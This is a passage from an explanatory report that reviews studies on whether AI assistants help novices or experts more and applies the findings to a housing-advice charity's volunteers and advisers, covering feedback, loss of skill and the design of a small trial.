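| Study and task | AI | Could people use its output as it was? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer service | Before April 2023 | Often | Novices gained most |
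| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, new product | GPT-4, 2023 | Yes | Weaker half gained most |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, business case | GPT-4, 2023 | Yes, but it was often wrong | AI lowered accuracy |
| Otis and colleagues, running a business | GPT-4, 2023 | No | Weak businesses lost |
| Vendraminelli and colleagues, article | IG's own tool, by 2025 | Partly | Technologists gained nothing |
| Cruces and colleagues, reply to an email | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Yes | Less educated gained most |
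| Zhang and colleagues, biology questions | Several models, 2025 | Yes | Novices gained a lot |

Whether people can use the output as it is seems to explain the most. In the Argentine experiment, participants could submit the assistant's reply almost unchanged, and those who relied on it heavily did well even if they put in little effort. A Kenyan shopkeeper couldn't do that because, as Otis and colleagues pointed out in their draft, business advice has to be put into practice and can't be copied and pasted.

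Suppose the assistant gives two shopkeepers the same four suggestions, which would change their profits by −12%, −4%, +4% and +16% (invented figures). Someone who picked at random would gain 1% on average. If one shopkeeper recognises the best suggestion and the other chooses a price cut that turns out to be the worst, their changes in profit differ by 28 percentage points. If the assistant had given only its best suggestion, both could have gained 16%.

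The distance between a person's own field and the task matters at IG, but it can't be the main explanation. The biology novices gained a lot although they were about as far from the subject as anyone could be, while the weaker Kenyan owners did worse although they were working on their own businesses. Distance probably harms people when they have to choose or edit, because that requires judgement they don't have.

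The speed of feedback is a weaker explanation still. It fits these two studies, since a support agent can often see within minutes whether a suggestion has solved the customer's problem, while a shopkeeper who cuts prices may need months to separate the effect from ordinary ups and downs. But the people in Argentina gained even though nobody told them, while they were writing their replies, whether the replies were any good. Quick feedback may matter more for what people learn over time than for how they do on one task.

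The age of the models is harder to rule out. Both studies in which AI made people do worse used GPT-4 in 2023, and current models are far more capable. They may well answer the consulting case correctly. They may also give the Kenyan owners fewer bad suggestions, so choosing well would matter less. But the customer service study used an even older model and found large gains for novices, so age alone doesn't explain the split. Repeating the Kenyan experiment with a current model would show how much of the loss came from bad suggestions.

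The split can also appear within one profession, such as software development. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers in which an AI assistant helped the less experienced ones more. They also cite an analysis of data on more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to the experienced ones. A novice can use the AI's answer whole when the task is to write a short function, but not when it is to decide how a large program should fit together.

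### Knowing the subject or knowing the tool

If novices do worse with AI advice because they choose badly when to follow it, an organisation could teach them the subject or how to use AI. Two studies of students support different approaches.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students at a Texas university spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only ChatGPT, and others could use anything except AI. The ChatGPT group did better on average in the final test. Their gains depended on how they had rated their own skill at prompting a model and checking its output, not on their earlier grades or knowledge. Students who rated themselves low gained little or did worse.

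By contrast, *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) found that knowing the subject mattered more. The study followed 36 graduate students who analysed data with an AI assistant as part of a course. On homework, where they had plenty of time, students with more technical experience did better, while familiarity with AI and communication skills made no clear difference. In classroom tasks of about 15 minutes, technical experience gave no clear advantage.

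The evidence from Ma and colleagues seems more relevant to the charity, even though their group was small. In the Texas study, the subject was AI itself, so students who rated their AI skills highly may have known or cared more about it. In Kenya, too, owners who already used ChatGPT at least once a week did not benefit significantly more than the others. Candelon and Bojinov report that the technologists at IG were good with AI tools, and they advise companies to teach the basics of the subject before AI skills.

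Helping novices structure a task may be an easy substitute for some of that knowledge. In the Texas study, Anand and Idan gave some of the novices a map of the topics to study and a suggested order. These novices' results varied less than those of other novices with ChatGPT. An adviser at the charity could similarly write a one-page list of what to settle in a deposit dispute, and volunteers could work through it with the assistant.

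### Whether people learn to judge advice

Most experiments give people no chance to learn when an AI is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 of the papers included participants who learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

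With feedback, people using AI did 0.12 standard deviations better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Without feedback, they did 0.17 worse, though either true difference could be zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers, with people doing 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. This makes sense, because an explanation helps only someone who has learned which explanations tend to go with right answers.

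The comparison is between studies, none of which randomly assigned half its participants to receive feedback. Researchers may find it easiest to give feedback on tasks that people can learn quickly anyway. Berger and colleagues also examined three experiments with data for each case, and found that people came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, but only if the task gave them some sign of when the AI was right.

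Ma and colleagues found that students wrote better prompts after being shown how to use AI, but concluded that learning to judge the results probably takes guided practice.

The charity could use the 100 chatbot answers its lawyer has already marked for such practice. The lawyer found 92 of them right. A volunteer could read an answer, decide whether to accept it, and then see the lawyer's verdict. Thirty answers chosen at random would include only two or three wrong ones, which is too few to learn from. The charity could instead use all 8 wrong answers and 22 right ones, but it should tell the volunteers that the chatbot is normally right 92% of the time. Otherwise, they may conclude that it is wrong about a quarter of the time and override it too often.

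### Whether people lose the skill to do without

People who let an AI do their work may also learn less. Cruces and colleagues cite three studies in which people who had used AI in place of their own effort later did worse without it. They tested for the same effect in Argentina. After the main task, they took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the business problem and recall some details.

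People who had used AI did no worse than those who had not. The less educated group did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, but was still 0.20 behind more educated people who had also used AI. People who had used the assistant heavily did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves. They chose how hard to work, so the effort itself may not explain the difference.

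This follow-up came minutes later and was about the same problem, so it mainly shows that people had taken in what they submitted. We can't tell from it whether they would solve the next problem better or worse, or what happens after a year of relying on AI. Encouragingly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that the assistant helped support agents learn on the job.

Loss of skill matters more for a volunteer who is meant to become an adviser than for Ben, who never planned to become a housing lawyer and loses little if the chatbot handles his question about the carpet. Suppose that after a year of answering questions without AI, a volunteer would be right 70% of the time, while one who copies the assistant's answers would still be right only 50% of the time on her own. The second volunteer gives tenants better advice during that year, because with the assistant's help she is right about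 75% of the time, but the charity is left with someone who can't tell when the assistant is wrong.

Olga Pirog, who used to lead data and AI at IG, raises a similar worry in the Harvard Business Review article. She says companies that hire only experts to edit what AI produces destroy the supply of future experts. The charity could have its trainees answer one case in five without AI and compare their answers with an adviser's. Twenty such cases would give only a rough idea of one trainee's accuracy, but the whole group's results would show whether trainees' unaided skill was rising or falling.

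### What this means for the charity

The charity should decide separately for each kind of task. Volunteers should get the assistant before advisers do for questions with a definite answer that they can pass on unchanged, such as the deadline for returning a deposit. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, as in the top row of the first table, and volunteers answer 800 questions a month while advisers answer 200. The volunteers would then give 200 more right answers a month, and the advisers only about 9 more.

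That assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If the advisers handle the evictions, a mistake in one of their cases may do much more harm than one about a deposit. The advisers should get the assistant first if an eviction mistake does more than about 22 times as much harm, because 200 is about 22 times 9. But the assistant may also be least accurate on evictions. If it is right on only 60% of them, giving it to the advisers would make their advice slightly worse, and the charity shouldn't do so even if it were free.

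Open-ended problems need a different arrangement. A tenant behind on the rent might get five suggestions from a chatbot, including a repayment plan, a claim for benefits and a new loan. The Kenyan shopkeepers faced a similar choice, and the tenants who most need help may be the least able to make it. An adviser could spend ten minutes choosing the right option with the tenant, and a volunteer could then use the chatbot to draft the letter. Holtz similarly suggests combining AI advice with human coaches.

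Candelon and Bojinov recommend almost the reverse, with mixed teams using AI to come up with ideas and specialists carrying them out. That suited IG, where planning an article took less expertise than writing it. With rent arrears, choosing the plan is the hard part and the letter is routine. An organisation therefore has to find out which step in its own work needs the judgement, rather than copy IG's division of work.

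The charity can test its choice with a small trial. It could give the assistant to a random half of the volunteers and a random half of the advisers, have the lawyer mark a sample of the answers, and report the results for volunteers and advisers separately. A single average could hide a loss in one group behind a gain in the other, as it did in Kenya.

The trial needs far fewer answers from the volunteers than from the advisers. If the assistant raises the volunteers' accuracy from 50% to 75%, the lawyer will almost certainly detect the difference by marking 100 answers with it and 100 without. The lawyer would have to mark nearly 700 with and 700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 85% to 90% among the advisers. At £30 an answer, that would cost about £41,000, more than the charity would sensibly pay to confirm such a small gain.

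The lawyer should also mark the assistant's unedited answers to the same questions. If 80% of these are right, but only 75% of the answers from volunteers using the assistant are, the volunteers' changes are doing more harm than good. The charity could then ask volunteers to pass the assistant's answers on unchanged, and to send a case to an adviser if they know a fact the assistant didn't have.
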